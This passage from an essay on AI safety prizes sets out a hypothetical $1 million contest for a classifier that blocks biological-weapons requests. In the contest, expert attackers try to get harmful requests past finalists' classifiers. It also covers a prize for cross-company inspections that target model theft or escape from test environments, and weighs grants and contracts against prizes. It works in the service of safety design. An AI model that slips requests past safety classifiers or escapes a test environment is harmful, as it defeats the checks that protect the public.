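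A small developer could instead send users' requests to a service that runs the classifier and returns a verdict. The developer would not need its own copy of the classifier, but the service would receive private conversations, and every check would take slightly longer. Neither arrangement helps much with a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run it without the classifier.

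Licensees should also have to tell one another when they find a way around the method. Otherwise one company could fix its own copy while the same attack kept working against the others.

The broader licence costs the team more because the team gives up sales to nearly all its likely customers. By the claim-or-decline calculation, the sponsor must offer a larger prize to get the same method, or let the team charge large companies a fee with a published limit. Public release requires no security checks by the sponsor and reaches the most people. It is the better choice for a training procedure with no sensitive parts, but the sponsor can't withdraw the procedure if it turns out to have some.

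### A $1 million prize for a misuse classifier

Suppose a non-profit sponsor wants a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It puts $1 million in escrow and holds the contest in four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Payment | Who sees the method | What happens if a team declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open round, three months | Sealed machines score programs on requests about less dangerous subjects | None | Nobody | The sponsor deletes its program |
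| Closed round, four months | Five vetted finalists' programs train on private examples, take the final test and face expert attackers | $40,000 to each finalist | Eight attackers and three judges | It gets nothing, and the next team takes its place |
| Award | Judges check the two best entries, and the winner signs the licence | $500,000 | Judges, then licensed developers | It keeps its $40,000, and the runner-up gets the offer if it qualified |
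| Follow-up, one year later | An outside engineer installs the classifier, and new attackers test it | $300,000 if it passes | The engineer, the attackers and licensed developers | It keeps the $500,000, and the licence continues |

To qualify, a classifier must miss at most 5% of harmful requests and block at most 2% of harmless ones on the final test. These limits are about half of HaloGuard's error rates on public benchmarks, though the figures would be hard to compare if the final test were harder than those benchmarks. Before announcing the target, the sponsor would check that AI agents can't already reach it cheaply.

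Specialists would write 400 harmful requests for the final test, each paired with a similar harmless one, and each finalist would take the test once. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would usually miss between 3% and 7% of the harmful requests, so small differences between finalists shouldn't decide the winner.

The attackers would decide the winner instead. Each of the eight would know how the five finalists work and spend 40 hours on each one, in random order. An attacker succeeds by finding a technique that gets at least half of a fresh set of harmful requests past the classifier. A classifier qualifies if at least five of the eight attackers fail, and the one that the most attackers fail to beat wins. The winning team would then get a month to repair the weaknesses before any developer installed the classifier.

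Finalists have to reveal their designs to 11 people before they know who has won, so these terms protect them less than Netflix's did. The $40,000 compensates them for that risk and for four months of work. If a finalist later refuses the licence, the attackers and judges must still keep its method secret and may not use it. If nobody qualifies, the sponsor keeps the remaining $800,000 and can try again.

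The cost of judging depends heavily on how many people enter, which is hard to predict. Rethink Priorities estimated that ordinary bug bounties attract one participant for every $50 of prize money, which would mean 20,000 participants for this prize. SafeBench drew nearly 100 entries for $250,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, and the same rate would produce about 400 entries. The estimate below assumes that 1,000 teams each submit 20 programs and that experts are paid $150 an hour.

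| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the final test | 400 pairs at $500 each | $200,000 |
| Scoring the open round | 20,000 runs of ten minutes, at $2 an hour | $7,000 |
| Attacking the finalists | 1,600 hours | $240,000 |
| Judging the two best entries | Three judges, 40 hours per entry | $36,000 |
| Follow-up installation and attacks | 480 hours | $72,000 |
| Staff, legal work, vetting and security | Rough allowance | $300,000 |
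| Total | | $855,000 |

Judging, including the attacks and the follow-up, makes up $355,000 of this. Paying the attackers is the largest part, although the amount is in line with the $300,000 in prizes that Kahn reported for Gray Swan's October contest. Automatic scoring saves a lot of money in the open round. If three judges each spent 25 minutes on every one of the 1,000 entries instead, they would cost about $187,500 and learn less about whether the classifiers worked.

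The step from the open round to the closed one is the least certain part of the design. A team that is good at blocking requests about fraud may be poor at blocking requests about viruses, and a specialist in viruses may finish too low to become a finalist. The sponsor could reserve one of the five places for a team that finished outside the top four but has relevant expertise, though this would make the contest somewhat less open.

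### A prize for inspections between AI companies

Some sensitive material can't leave an AI company. In October 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting safety inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would concentrate on dangers that arise before a model's release, such as its theft or its escape from a test environment. The fund says the investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if other funders gave $10 million.

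The ISPA prize is for non-governmental organisations, according to the Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). An independent group with auditing expertise starts and supervises each inspection on the public's behalf. It hires a rival AI company as a contractor to supply extra experts, computing power and AI tools. The company under inspection must agree.

This prize rewards an organisation for getting competitors to cooperate, so it is neither a method prize nor a flaw bounty. It also shows that a sponsor can offer a large public prize for work while keeping the details private. The rival company supplies expertise that an independent auditor might lack, but its engineers could learn valuable secrets. The companies would need stricter limits on the use of remembered information than a contest's judges do, perhaps including a period when the inspectors may not work on related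 products. The rival could instead provide computing power and tools without sending people.

An excellent auditor could lose because no company would let it in. The prize may persuade auditors to organise inspections, but $20 million is a small sum to a leading AI company, so the companies will need other reasons to take part. Paying for the start of inspections also risks rewarding a quick visit that finds nothing. A sponsor could divide such a prize between a signed agreement, a completed inspection and evidence that the company fixed what the inspectors found.

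### When is a grant, a contract or a job better?

The strongest argument against the $1 million classifier prize is that its full cost of $1,855,000 would pay for more than 12,000 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, or about six researchers for a year. The sponsor could vet them once, show them the dangerous examples and let them work with the attackers from the first week. The researchers could share every failed attempt instead of hiding it from rivals. Far fewer outsiders would have a reason to study the problem, and the sponsor would own a method that its staff knew how to update.

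*AI safety prizes* adds that a prize may draw researchers away from more important work, and that people with little money or a strong dislike of risk may not enter. Both problems are worse when the methods are sensitive, because losing teams that have promised secrecy can't fully use their work to build a reputation.

A grant is better when nobody can yet write a fair test, or when researchers need equipment before they can begin. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund has funded work close to the classifier example. It supported Apollo Research to build monitors for scheming AI agents and the California Institute of Technology to detect certain protein-based biological threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 grant round, over three times the maximum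 inspection prize. Its recommendations include $1,174,000 for Trustless TEE, a secure-hardware project, and $598,000 for TamperSec, which works on protecting AI hardware.

A contract suits a task that the sponsor can specify and a known team can do, such as writing test questions or attacking the finalists' methods. It also suits maintaining a classifier after the award, since a prize pays for a method only once. Hiring is better when the work requires regular access to a company's secrets or dangerous data over several years, so a company protecting its own unreleased model will usually need employees.

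A prize still has its usual advantage when the sponsor has a good test but doesn't know who can pass it. If the method is sensitive, the sponsor also needs a harmless version of the problem that resembles the real one closely enough to identify good teams.

The tools Delaney favours for checking what AI developers do with their hardware may meet these conditions better than misuse classifiers. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry use charitable money to launch prizes for such tools. It also wants the consortium to create hardware test sites open to companies, public bodies and non-profits, which would let people enter without first buying a data centre's equipment.

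A sponsor that is unsure could start with only the open round of the classifier contest and a small prize. If the best entries were no better than what its own staff or AI agents could build, it could stop before any outsider had seen dangerous material and spend the remaining money on a contract.
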